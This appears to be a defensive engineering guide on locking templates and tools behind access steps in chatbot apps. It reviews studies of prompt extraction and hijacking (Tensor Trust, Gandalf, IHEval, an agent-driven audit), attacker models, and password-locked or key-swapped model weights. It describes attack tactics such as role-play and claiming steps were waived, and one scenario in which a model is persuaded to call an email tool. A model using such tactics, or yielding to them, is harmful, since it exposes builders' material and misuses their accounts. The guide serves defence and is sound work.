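| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 Sol |
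| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, V4.1 Flash | None |

Newer models generally did better, but not always. GPT-5 kept the string, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all disclosed it.

One disclosure shows that the model followed a user's request over an explicit order in its system prompt at least once. It doesn't show how often this happens, because a model that gives way once in a thousand conversations could produce the same result as one that gives way every time. The string also had no meaning, so a model that disclosed it might still withhold something that looked like a bank card number. The result applies only to the model tested, not to others from the same company.

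The audit's attempts on the other 50 models failed. These models were tested harder than the rest because the researchers concentrated on whichever models were left. When a person steered the agent, about 2,700 conversations produced only one more disclosure. This is good evidence of progress, but a different attacker might have succeeded.

The audit is also a useful check on PasswordEval, a test in which seven OpenAI and Google models refused almost all ordinary requests made without the password. All seven disclosed the string to Serpa and colleagues' agent. A near-perfect refusal rate on fixed requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse someone who can change their approach.

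Access steps are harder to protect than the string in the audit. The audit's prompt included an instruction not to confirm or deny guesses, but the lecturer's assistant has to confirm a right guess to let a student in. It also has to use the template openly with every student who completes the steps, and any of them can pass on what they see. The audit counted only exact copies, so a model that passed could still have described a template in its own words.

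### What belongs in the prompt

OWASP advises builders not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it "as a security control". It recommends keeping keys, passwords and details of users' permissions out of the prompt, and having systems outside the model decide who may do what. Those systems should give the same answer to the same request and keep a record that someone can check. If an app's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP suggests using separate agents, each with only the permissions its task requires.

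OWASP considers the real risk to be letting the model handle authorization, not disclosure of the prompt. This is right about the email tool, because the model would still decide who could send messages even if the lecturer's prompt never leaked. It applies less well to the template, where disclosure is itself the loss.

According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition of the list renames the entry "hidden context exposure" and extends it to anything in the context that isn't meant for users. The wider scope matters to a builder who moves the codes from the prompt into an attached file, because the file's contents still enter the same context. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, says in the announcement of the new edition that security has to rest on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled (OWASP, 2026).

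The lecturer's template is fit to hand out in class and the code changes every term, so little in the prompt needs to stay secret. One sentence asking the assistant not to recite its instructions is enough to put off a curious student, and longer protective text isn't worth the risk of confusing the other students.

A leak of the consultant's prompt would expose far more confidential information if the prompt included 40 client codes or extracts from other charities' applications. No wording would make it safe to include those, so the consultant has to keep them out of the model's context until a server has checked who is asking.

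## When users keep trying to talk the model past the steps

Even if the lecturer's prompt never leaks, a student who never learns the course code might still get the assistant to use the locked template to comment on a draft. The student might persuade the model that the steps are already complete, or that the rules don't apply in this case.

Remedies for a leak don't help with this failure. Changing the course code every term keeps out people who have learned the old one, but not someone who never needed a code. A longer code doesn't help either, because nobody is trying to guess it. Keeping secrets out of the template limits the harm if a student reads it, but not if a student gets the model to email a stranger from the lecturer's account.

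### Getting in without the code

Much of the early evidence comes from *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a game in which each player protected a simulated bank account with a prompt. The prompt told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply "access granted" only to someone who entered a secret code. Other players attacked the account without seeing the prompt or the code. If the model granted access, the attacker took some of the money, and if it refused, the defender earned a little. The game saved a defence only if the model accepted the right code, so players couldn't win by refusing everyone.

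Players submitted 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. Toyer and colleagues distinguished extraction, in which the attacker learns enough from the model to work out the code, from hijacking, in which the attacker gets the model to grant access without the code.

Hijacking is the more common failure when researchers replay these attacks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test with 776 hijacking attacks and 570 extraction attacks. Across eight runs, the model wrongly granted access in 90.2% of the failures. In the worst run it granted access 1,039 times, so at least 263 of the extraction attacks opened the account instead. The test counted a leaked code only if the model repeated it exactly, so it missed hints.

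A prompt can pass an ordinary check and still have this weakness. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) found in the game's records one short message that had opened 43 accounts with 36 different codes, though it contained none of them. Each account's prompt accepted its own code and refused a wrong guess, so a builder who tried one correct code and one wrong one would have thought the prompt worked. Dongol selected these accounts because the message had opened them, so the number doesn't show how often the message failed on other accounts.

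A program that compares a short message with a stored code can't make this mistake, because the message can't equal 36 different codes. Dongol proves a similar result for a simplified support desk where a model checks customers' credentials. The desk meets his security standard exactly when no single message gets the model to accept two different credentials. A builder can test for this by changing the code in the prompt and resending a message that got through. If it gets through again, the model isn't really checking the code.

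Toyer and colleagues also measured whether models still accepted the right code. Small Llama 2 models resisted hijacking partly because they refused so many inputs, including valid codes, and Claude 2 often treated the right code as an attack. In the game, a player who had extracted the right code sometimes had to enter it several times.

### Whether models put the builder first

Changing which parts of the text were labeled as the builder's and which as the user's made little difference to the results with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training in the instruction hierarchy is supposed to make those labels matter. To test whether it does, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reused attacks from Tensor Trust in *IHEval*. They wrote new system prompts that told a model to grant access only for the right password, then sent it ordinary password attempts, attempts to get in without the password, and attempts to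 extract the password or the prompt.

The table gives the percentage each model handled correctly, for six of the 13 models they tested. All date from 2024.

| Model | Ordinary password attempts | Attempts to get in without the password | Attempts to extract the password or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2 | 91.2 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.6 | 70.3 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97.6 | 46.6 | 60.1 |
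| Qwen-2 72B | 97.5 | 36.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.8 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Mistral Large | 97.7 | 23.9 | 18.8 |

All six models handled ordinary attempts well, but those results were almost useless for predicting how the models would handle other kinds of attempts. GPT-4o mini resisted 95.5% of the attempts to extract its password and prompt, but nearly 30% of the attempts to get in without the password succeeded.

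Stricter system prompts, which covered a wider range of attacks, raised the average share of break-in attempts that models resisted from 30.6% to 43.7%. A general reminder that the system prompt outranks the user had little effect. Averaged over the two kinds of attack, GPT-4o's score went from 94.0% to 93.1% with the reminder, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 24.8% to 28.5%. The lecturer would therefore do better to spell out what the assistant must not accept than to tell it whose instructions come first.

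Later models do better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models generally respected the hierarchy well in tests designed to strain it. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5-Mini resisted 76% of the Tensor Trust attacks when the rule was in the developer's message. After they trained it further, it resisted 91%, and its score on harmless requests that resembled the attacks hardly changed.

### What a refusal gives away

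These tests all replay fixed messages, as did PasswordEval, where one piece of text undid most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals. But a determined user reads each reply and adjusts the next message.

A refusal can help the user plan the next attempt. If the lecturer's assistant replies that it can comment as soon as the student confirms the draft is their own, the student learns that the model is treating the first two steps as complete. A stock refusal from a filter shows that the model itself might have answered. A reply that partly complies shows that the approach is worth pursuing. The user can then try the most promising approach in a new conversation, where the model has no record of the failed attempts.

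Builders could make the model refuse with the same message every time and give no reason. That would add only a little protection, and for the lecturer, helping students who mistype the code matters more.

Users also learn from one another. Tensor Trust players studied the attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts and reused the best parts. Over nine weeks, the most popular approach changed from plain orders to role-play and then to unusual strings of characters that disrupted the model. People attacking a custom GPT can likewise share what works.

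Automated attackers can use feedback too, as the agent in the NEVAN audit did. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of their improved GPT-5-Mini, rewarding the attacker whenever it got the copy to break a rule. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed throughout training. It improved much more slowly when a second copy of GPT-5-Mini checked the replies.

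### Five defences against persistent players

The largest experiment on persistent users comes from Gandalf, a game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password in its prompt. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues ran a randomised version for just over five weeks in autumn 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users (*Gandalf the Red*, 2025). The software gave each player one of three OpenAI models in one of three settings: a general chatbot, a text summariser, or a chatbot that was supposed to talk only about wizards.

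Players began with an undefended chatbot and moved up a level each time they entered the right password. The next level had a short prompt telling the model not to reveal the password. Three more followed in random order:

- The word filter kept the short prompt and blocked messages containing certain words, as well as replies containing the password.
- The second-model check kept the short prompt and had another copy of the model look for a leak.
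- The long prompt described in detail what the model should refuse, with examples.

The last level combined the long prompt with both checks.

The researchers also sent the defended chatbots 1,000 ordinary requests and 60 borderline ones, which were harmless but looked suspicious, such as a question about protecting passwords. The table shows the results for GPT-4 as a general chatbot.

| Defence | Sessions in which the player failed | Average prompts a successful player sent | Ordinary requests refused | Borderline requests refused |
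|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Word filter | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Second-model check | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long prompt | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All combined | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

Most players got past the short prompt within a few messages. The combined defence seems weaker than the long prompt alone, but only people who had beaten every other level got to play it. Those who beat it sent about 87 prompts on average, and few students would send that many to get comments on an essay.

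It's hard to say how often players beat the combined level. The paper's main text reports that 2.9% of those who played it succeeded in the general setting, 6.3% in the summarising one and 6.4% in the wizard one. But the table of failure rates implies success rates from 0% to 42%, depending on the model and setting. Few people reached the level, and the researchers left it out of another analysis for lack of data. Between 0.4% and 1.0% of all players beat it, so the combined defence was strong but some people got through.

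The ranking of the defences is also uncertain, because Pfister and colleagues put more work into the long prompt than into the second-model check. The check used the same model as the chatbot, so a message that worked on one was likely to work on the other.

Combining defences helped because they caught different prompts. The researchers took the last prompt from each session, removed those that the short prompt alone could stop, and tested the rest against all three middle defences. Only 14.5% of these prompts were stopped by every one of them.

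Narrowing the chatbot's job also seemed to help. With each of the three models, players completed about a quarter to a third fewer levels against the summarising tool than against the general chatbot. If students only need comments on their essays, an assistant limited to that task may be harder to divert than one that will discuss anything.

The word filter had the highest cost for honest users. With GPT-4 it blocked about a quarter of the borderline requests.

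The long prompt's drawback was harder to notice. It caused hardly any refusals of ordinary requests, but GPT-4's median reply was about 15% shorter than without a defence, compared with 2% shorter for the short prompt. Shorter replies aren't always worse, but students use the lecturer's assistant to get detailed comments, and nobody would report a missing paragraph as a refusal.

The researchers work for Lakera, a security vendor that stands to gain if builders decide prompts alone aren't enough. The models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably resist more. Gandalf's players had to extract the password, so the experiment shows what persistence can achieve against a defended prompt but doesn't measure how often people get in without the code.

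### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model that refuses a stranger 98% of the time may seem safe enough. But suppose the stranger keeps opening new conversations, each with the same 2% chance of success. The chance of failing n times in a row is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of getting in at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

for p = 0.02 and n = 50. The stranger passes even odds at the 35th conversation. The table shows how the result changes with the chance per attempt.

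| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% |

The bottom row is close to what OpenAI reports for a recent model. GPT-Red, an OpenAI model trained to attack others, succeeded in about 0.05% of its direct attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). At that rate, an attacker would need nearly 1,400 attempts for an even chance of one success. Hardly anyone would type that many, but a script could send them if the app allows it. The rate is an average over OpenAI's test environments, so a particular builder's prompt could do better or worse.

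The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the user learns from each refusal, later attempts have a better chance. More generally, if pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, then:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This also covers the opposite case, in which a user keeps repeating an approach that the model reliably refuses, and later attempts add little.

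In tests, average success rates tend to rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the simple formula predicts, because the formula treats each attempt as independent. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for attacks hidden in material that a model reads, rather than in messages from its user. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and 20.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with about 38% if the attempts had been independent. Against Claude Opus 5, only 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts.

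One likely reason is that some test cases are much easier to break than others. Suppose a fifth of them break on 15.5% of attempts and the rest never do. A single attempt then succeeds 3.1% of the time on average, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeds about 18% of the time. But if a builder's prompt is in the weak fifth, the chance that it breaks within 15 attempts is 92%. The builder can't tell from the average which group the prompt is in.

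Guo and colleagues measured the effect of persistence directly with 127 paid testers. For each combination of a model and a type of rule, they usually offered $510, to be shared among everyone who broke the rule. Testers made about 33 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini. Only 1.5% of attempts succeeded, but testers broke the rule in 36.2% of tasks, close to the 39% expected if each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success.

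After the extra training, testers tried harder, making about 52 attempts per task, and succeeded in 11.7% of tasks. When a second copy of the model also checked each reply, they succeeded in 7.1%. Persistence therefore works much less often with better training and a second check, but it still sometimes works.

The same arithmetic applies to a crowd. If 50 people each try once, with an independent 2% chance of getting past the steps, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If one of them then posts the message that worked, the next person's chance may be far higher than 2%.

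### Limiting the number of attempts

Pfister and colleagues tested whether ending a session after three flagged messages would stop persistent users. They took successful Gandalf sessions in which the last message had escaped every filter, and ran each player's earlier messages through the same filters. The three-message limit would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because players usually made several clumsy attempts that the filters flagged before the one that worked.

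This was a calculation from recorded play, and it counted only a player's first session at each level. A real player could have started another session after being cut off, with a better idea of what to avoid.

Honest users can also trigger the filters. If each message has a chance p of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance that a user gets through L messages with fewer than three alarms is:

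(1 − p)ᴸ + L·p·(1 − p)ᴸ⁻¹ + ½·L·(L − 1)·p²·(1 − p)ᴸ⁻²

With GPT-4 and the combined defence, 1.9% of ordinary requests set off a false alarm. At that rate, fewer than one user in a thousand would be cut off within ten messages. For borderline requests the rate is 26.3%, and about half of users who sent only those would be cut off within ten messages. A student writing about online security might send borderline messages throughout a conversation, so the lecturer would have to choose the limit with such students in mind.

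A limit on attempts works only if the user can't reset it, but each new chat resets the lecturer's limit of three wrong codes. Someone trying to talk the model past the steps may also never enter a code, so the count stays at zero.

A server that tracks accounts can count failed attempts across conversations. If it allows each account three conversations that don't reach the final step, a stranger with a 2% chance of success per conversation has a 5.9% chance overall. But someone who can create 17 free accounts gets 51 conversations and is back to 64%. The limit therefore works only if accounts are hard to obtain in bulk, as university logins are. A custom GPT's builder can't impose this limit on the chat itself.

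The limit would also lock out some honest students. At GPT-4o's rate in PasswordEval, about 42% would fail at least one of three independent steps in a given conversation. Even if each conversation's outcome were independent of the others, about 7% would fail three times in a row and lose access. More would lose access if the way they write caused the refusals.

If a lecturer's server recognises students' accounts, it can compare the code itself, so there is less need for the model to judge it. In Dongol's replay, ordinary software that made this comparison accepted each account's own code and refused the message that had opened all 43.

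## Keeping locked material out of the model's reach until a server releases it

A server that checks the course code can also hold back the material the code unlocks. A model can't disclose text that isn't in its context, however often or cleverly a student asks. If the lecturer moves the two-page feedback template from the system prompt to a server, a student who hasn't finished the access steps can get the model to make up a template, but not to print the lecturer's.

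If the template isn't in the context, no number of attempts will extract it from the model. The server's code still has to be right, but programmers can test it in the usual ways.

Some builders were already changing a model's instructions as the user progressed, to leave out those that had nothing to do with the current message. A contributor to *There's No Way to Protect Custom GPT Instructions* described a language instructor with one prompt for teaching at the learner's level, another for an exam and a third for giving the results. The technique also works as a lock if a server decides when to change the prompt.

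### The request sequence

Suppose the lecturer runs the course assistant as a web app, where students sign in with their university accounts. The page has a chat, a separate box for the course code and a tick box for confirming that the draft is the student's own. Whenever a student submits something, the server goes through the same sequence:

1. It identifies the student's account.
2. It looks up the stage it has stored for that account.
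3. It checks whether the submission completes that stage and, if so, stores the next one.
4. It builds a system prompt from the general rules and the current stage's instructions.
5. It sends the model this prompt, the conversation and the new message, then returns the reply to the student.

In pseudocode:

```
on each submission:
    student = check_sign_in(request)
    stage = stored_stage(student)

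    if stage is CODE and valid_code(request.code, student):
        stage = READING
    else if stage is READING and judge(request.text) is "PASS":  # model judges
        stage = CONFIRMATION
    else if stage is CONFIRMATION and request.box_ticked:
        stage = OPEN

    store(student, stage)
    prompt = GENERAL_RULES + INSTRUCTIONS[stage]
    return write_reply(prompt, stored_chat(student), request.text)  # model phrases
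```

Only the instructions for OPEN contain the template. The model still writes every reply, so it can explain the steps, suggest where to look in the chapter and help a confused student. It also judges the answer to the reading question. Ordinary code does everything else, including keeping the steps in order, so a student can't skip all three steps with one persuasive message.

The model judges the student's answer in a separate call that contains only that answer and the lecturer's standard. The server accepts only the word PASS from this call and discards any other output. A student might get the model to pass a bad answer, but they won't see the standard, even if the model's output includes it. The server also stores the conversation, so the student can't edit the assistant's earlier replies.

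Checking the course code and the tick box with ordinary code also helps honest students. At GPT-4o's rate in PasswordEval, about 83% of them would get through on the first try if the model checked only the reading question, compared with 58% if it checked all three steps, assuming the steps are independent.

### Better codes and limits that last

A longer code added little security while a model checked it, but it helps once a program does the checking. A random code of 16 letters and digits has 62¹⁶ possibilities, or about 4.8 × 10²⁸, if it is case-sensitive. The lecturer can safely ignore case, which leaves 36¹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁴. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about 250 billion years.

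A code like that doesn't need a strict lockout. A limit of 20 wrong entries a day per account would keep scripts from overloading the server and still let a student who mistyped the code three times try again. Limits matter more for short codes, such as four digits that the lecturer reads out in class. If the server allows three guesses per account, opening a new chat no longer resets the count, and even someone with 50 accounts would have only a 1.5% chance of guessing the code.

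The server can give each code an expiry date, such as the end of term. It can also issue one code per person and tie it to the first account that uses it, so a code posted online admits at most one stranger. The grant consultant could keep 40 client codes in a table on the server rather than in a prompt, and cancel one without changing the rest. The table could hold hashes instead of the codes themselves.

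Failed attempts also become visible. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, its guidance for developers who connect services to ChatGPT, recommends alerts for repeated sign-in failures and advises against storing the raw text of prompts unless necessary. Without reading clients' conversations, the consultant could find out that someone had spent an afternoon guessing codes.

### Signing in through an existing account

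The lecturer may not need a code, because the server can check a student's account against the university's enrolment list. For a tool inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Authentication* describes how this works with the OAuth sign-in standard.

When a student first uses a function that requires an account, ChatGPT opens the university's sign-in page. The student logs in there, so the password never appears in the conversation, and agrees to the permissions requested. ChatGPT then receives an access token, a digital pass that it attaches to later requests. On every request, the lecturer's server has to check that the token is genuine and unexpired, that the right sign-in service issued it for this server, and that it carries the necessary permissions.

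The server should also use that verified account to look up the student's stored stage. FastMCP, a framework for building such servers, uses validated credentials to select a user's stored data. The model doesn't supply the user's name, so a student can't get another student's stage by claiming to be them. If a request arrives without a sign-in, the function returns an error.

Having to sign in inconveniences honest users. OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* warns that some people may leave if they have to sign in immediately, and suggests letting them start signed out. The lecturer could let anyone ask about the steps and require an account only for the template.

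### Custom GPTs and plugins in late 2026

A custom GPT can reach a builder's server through actions. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* lists three authentication settings: none, an API key, or OAuth. Only OAuth identifies the student. An API key is a secret that one piece of software presents to another. Every student's request would carry the same key, so it would identify the lecturer's GPT but not the student who sent the request.

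OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. When a builder migrates one to a plugin, its actions don't transfer automatically, so the builder has to set up and test a replacement connection. According to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, a plugin can contain both skills and a server that the builder runs using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* tells builders to enforce authorization on the server for every request and "never rely on the model to decide whether a user has access".

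A builder can follow that advice and still put the template in the wrong place, such as a skill. This is an easy mistake to make because OpenAI suggests including templates in skills.

| Where the lecturer puts the template | Exposure before a student completes the steps |
|---|---|
| A skill or an attached file | The model can read it, and OpenAI lets workspace administrators download skills |
| The server's general instructions or tool descriptions | ChatGPT gives them to the model before any check |
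| The hidden part of a tool result | The model can't read it, but it has already left the server |
| A tool result sent only after the last step | None |

In a plugin, ChatGPT builds the prompt, so the lecturer's server can release text only through tool results. The model requests the next step from the server, receives the reading question and presents it to the student. It then sends the student's answer back to the server, which judges it in a separate call. A simpler tool would let ChatGPT's model report that the student had passed, but the judging would then happen in a conversation the student can steer. After the confirmation, the server returns the template, which stays in that conversation.

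OpenAI's *Plugins* sets further conditions for plugins in the company's public directory. They must not collect passwords, one-time codes or other access credentials. A course code probably counts as a credential, so students would have to enter it on the lecturer's sign-in page, not in the chat. The lecturer would also have to give OpenAI's reviewers a demonstration account with full access, because OpenAI rejects plugins whose sign-in has extra steps that reviewers can't complete.

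The consultant couldn't sell subscriptions through a public plugin because OpenAI currently allows plugins to sell only physical goods. Existing clients could still sign in and use what they had paid for. The plugin could show other visitors a message that the drafting function requires a paid account, but couldn't send them to a checkout page.

A lecturer without a server can host the MCP part on ChatGPT Sites. OpenAI offers Sites for this purpose on every ChatGPT plan, although workspace administrators may have to enable it. Anyone who receives the plugin also needs permission to view the Site.

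### After the template is released

Yang and colleagues found that 89% of live apps disclosed their instructions, so the lecturer should assume that once the server releases the template, any student who reaches the last stage can copy it in full. The consultant could limit the loss by having the server send only the past application closest to the client's fund, with names and budgets removed, instead of loading every past application when a client signs in.

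People also share access. If each code works with only one account, a student who wants to let a friend in has to lend the account. Many students would hesitate to lend a login that also opens their email, but they could still paste the friend's draft into their own conversation, which the server can't detect.

The reading question is still only as reliable as the model's judgement of the answers. Even if a bad answer has only a 2% chance of passing, a student who keeps trying will probably get one through. Limiting students to five attempts would reduce the chance to about 10%, but it would also shut out some honest students. Code could mark a multiple-choice question, but a student guessing among four options would pass a quarter of the time. Since the question is there to send students back to the chapter, the lecturer may as well allow unlimited attempts. The confirmation box gives the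 lecturer a dated record of the student's claim but doesn't verify it.

### Knowledge inside the model

A server can't withhold information that a model learned in training. That information is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and the model can use it in any conversation. In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to lock part of it by training models to answer certain questions only when a key was present.

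The key was a string of ten random tokens, which authorised users put in the system prompt. For each locked question, the researchers paired a detailed answer with a refusal. Training favoured the answer when the key was present and the refusal when it wasn't. In symbols, training reduced

L = −log σ(β · [log(f(y₊) / f₀(y₊)) − log(f(y₋) / f₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the favoured reply and y₋ is the other one. The model in training gives a reply probability f, and the original model gives it probability f₀. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. L falls as the ratio f/f₀ for the favoured reply grows compared with the same ratio for the other reply.

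Liu and colleagues locked medical knowledge in one experiment and facts about invented authors in another, using three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The models' general abilities changed little. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.2 to 63.9.

The medical lock worked well. The published precision and recall figures imply that, without the key, the models answered fewer than 1% of the locked medical questions. On the locked questions about authors, the same calculation gives about 1% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 11% for Llama 3 and 17% for the smaller Llama 2. The paper's summary score obscures these differences because the models were supposed to answer most of the test questions. A model that never refused would have scored 95.2 out of 100, and the locked models scored between 97 and 99.

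The researchers tested guessing with ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths. They report that the models refused every locked question, which is hard to reconcile with the answers about authors that the models gave without any key. Random guessing could not realistically find a ten-token key anyway, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, allows about 10⁴⁵ combinations. The researchers conclude that only an exact match works, but a proper test of that would include keys with a single wrong token.

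In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) object that a user who has the weights can retrain the model to answer without the key, and so doesn't need to guess it. Their evidence is a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on other password-locked models, in which training on a small number of examples recovered the locked abilities. They don't report the same attack on SudoLM, but SudoLM also relies on a key in the prompt.

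Their alternative, the tiered language model, uses a list of swaps as the key. The swaps exchange small components between layers and affect about 5% of the model's parameters. Anyone can run the released weights unchanged to get the public version. Someone with the key can make the swaps to get the private version, which has additional knowledge or abilities.

The researchers have to train both versions from the start, because making such swaps in a finished model ruins it. In the first stage, both versions learn from public text. The swappable parameters learn only from the private version's errors, while the rest learn from both versions' errors, so the public version comes to depend less on the parts that will change. In the second stage, only the swappable parameters learn from the private material. Training then reduces

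L = L(private) + β · D(public before, public now)

The first term measures the private version's errors on the new material, and the second, weighted by β, measures how far the public version's predictions have moved since the first stage.

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. The private version of the larger model learned Spanish, while the public version's Spanish didn't improve. In a separate instruction-following test, a judging model chose the private version's replies more than 85% of the time and the public version's about 15%. The smaller model recalled every fact it had learned about invented people in its private version and none in its public version.

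The researchers then attacked the smaller model. Retraining the public version on half of the invented biographies taught it those biographies but recovered none of the others. Part of the key was almost useless unless the attacker had more than 90% of it.

The retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks, because one invented person's salary gives no information about another's, whereas training on examples of a general ability can bring out the rest of that ability, as in Greenblatt's experiment. The researchers didn't run the biography test on a password-locked model for comparison, or test whether training on a little Spanish would recover the hidden Spanish. They acknowledge that their models are small, that they have no mathematical proof of security and that the swapped parts leave detectable traces in the weights.

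Training the private version on one step in 20 adds only about 5% to the computation, and the researchers estimate that the key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 266 kilobytes. A file that small is easy to distribute and to leak, and the developer can't cancel a leaked key for weights that people have already downloaded.

This matters most to developers who publish their weights, because users can then run the model without going through a server. The lecturer's students never have the weights of the model behind the course assistant, and the lecturer couldn't retrain it anyway. Locking the model's general knowledge of research methods wouldn't help either, since students could ask another chatbot. A builder who has trained a model on private documents can use a server in the same way as for the template. The server sends questions to that model only from accounts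 with permission to use it, and gives everyone else an ordinary model.

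## Blocking tools in code until the steps are complete

The course assistant's email tool needs a different lock from the template. The tool does harm only when it runs. The model writes the tool call, but the lecturer's server controls whether the tool runs.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the app sends the model a list of available tools along with the conversation. To call a tool, the model names it and gives its arguments, such as the text of an email.

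The lecturer's code can block the email tool by leaving it off the tool list or by checking each call before running it. Security engineers call the place where this check happens a policy enforcement point. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats it as the boundary between a model's request and the outside service.

### Two locks on the email tool

The server already stores each student's stage, so both locks take only a few lines:

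```
tools = [send_comments] if stored_stage(student) is OPEN else []
reply = model(prompt, stored_chat(student), tools)

for each tool call in reply:
    if call.name is not "send_comments":
        result = "Not sent: unknown tool"
    else if stored_stage(student) is not OPEN:
        result = "Not sent: steps incomplete"
    else if sent_today(student) >= 5:
        result = "Not sent: daily limit reached"
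    else:
        send(to = tutor_of(student), text = call.comments)
        result = "Sent"
```

OpenAI's software puts the tool descriptions into the system message, so a tool left off the list isn't in the context. This makes the model unlikely to offer a student an email it can't send. But it may still write a call to a missing tool, perhaps because a student has mentioned the name. A student could also restart the steps in a second browser tab after the model has received the list. The check before each call blocks the tool in both cases.

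Some builders may prefer to keep the tool list fixed, which saves money because the provider can reuse its processing of an unchanged prompt. OpenAI lets an app do this while restricting which of the listed tools the model can call. The model still reads the descriptions of the restricted tools, so they shouldn't contain anything confidential.

In a plugin, the lecturer has less control over the list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's specification, allows the list to depend on the permissions of the account making the request, but forbids changing it as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. A student's answer to the reading question arrives as one of those requests, so it shouldn't make the email tool appear. The simplest solution is to list the tool from the start and rely on the check before each call.

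Suppose a student using the plugin has completed only the code step. The student claims that the lecturer has waived the other steps, and the model believes it and calls the email tool. The server's log might read:

```
Signed-in account   student 1047
Stored stage        READING
Model's call        send_comments(comments = "Your draft ...")
Check               stage must be OPEN
Result              Not sent: steps incomplete
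```

Although the student has persuaded the model, the server sends nothing because the stored stage hasn't changed. The model receives the result and can tell the student what is left to do. The reading question is still the weak point, because a student who gets a bad answer accepted moves to the next stage.

### Who fills in the details

The lecturer's original prompt let the student supply the tutor's address, so anyone who got past the steps could email a stranger. In the code above, the model supplies only the comments. The server identifies the student from the university sign-in and looks up the tutor in the enrolment records. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments that their code already has.

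A permission check is much weaker if the model decides whose permissions to check. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) tested voice agents shared by several people, such as a family planning a trip. The agent has to name the person behind each tool call, and the software checks that person's permissions. But the software can't tell who was speaking, so a forbidden call can get through if the agent attributes a child's request to a parent.

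The same problem can arise in a plugin that tracks progress with an identifier that the model passes from one tool call to the next, because a student might supply someone else's identifier. The Model Context Protocol specification calls such an identifier "a name, not a capability" and recommends that servers check the caller's authorization every time they receive one.

The student's agreement to send can also come from outside the conversation. The web app could show the finished email with a Send button, and the server would send exactly that text when the student presses it. The model then couldn't change the message after the student approved it, or mistake a vague reply for a yes.

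### A billing line with locked account tools

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen voice agents on a system that follows this pattern. The agents answered simulated calls to a utility company's billing line. Each caller had two to four requests, such as explaining a bill, recording a payment or setting up instalments.

The agent first asks for an account number, a full name and one further detail, which can be the last four digits of a card, a postal code or the amount of the last bill. It passes these to a verification tool, which compares them with the company's records. Until the details match, none of the account tools will run, though the agent can still transfer the caller to a person. After a failed attempt, the verification tool returns the number of attempts left but not which detail was wrong. It stops accepting attempts after three failures.

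Once the caller passes verification, later tools use the verified account number instead of one supplied by the model. A caller who has verified one account therefore can't talk the agent into opening someone else's.

In 99.0% of gradable calls, the agent used no account tool and disclosed nothing from the account before verifying the caller. This figure includes calls in which the caller never passed verification. The agents made exactly the required account changes in only 54.8% of calls. Some forgot an action the caller had agreed to when the caller moved on to another request, and others stated the wrong policy limit. Background television caused particular trouble because agents often treated it as the caller's speech.

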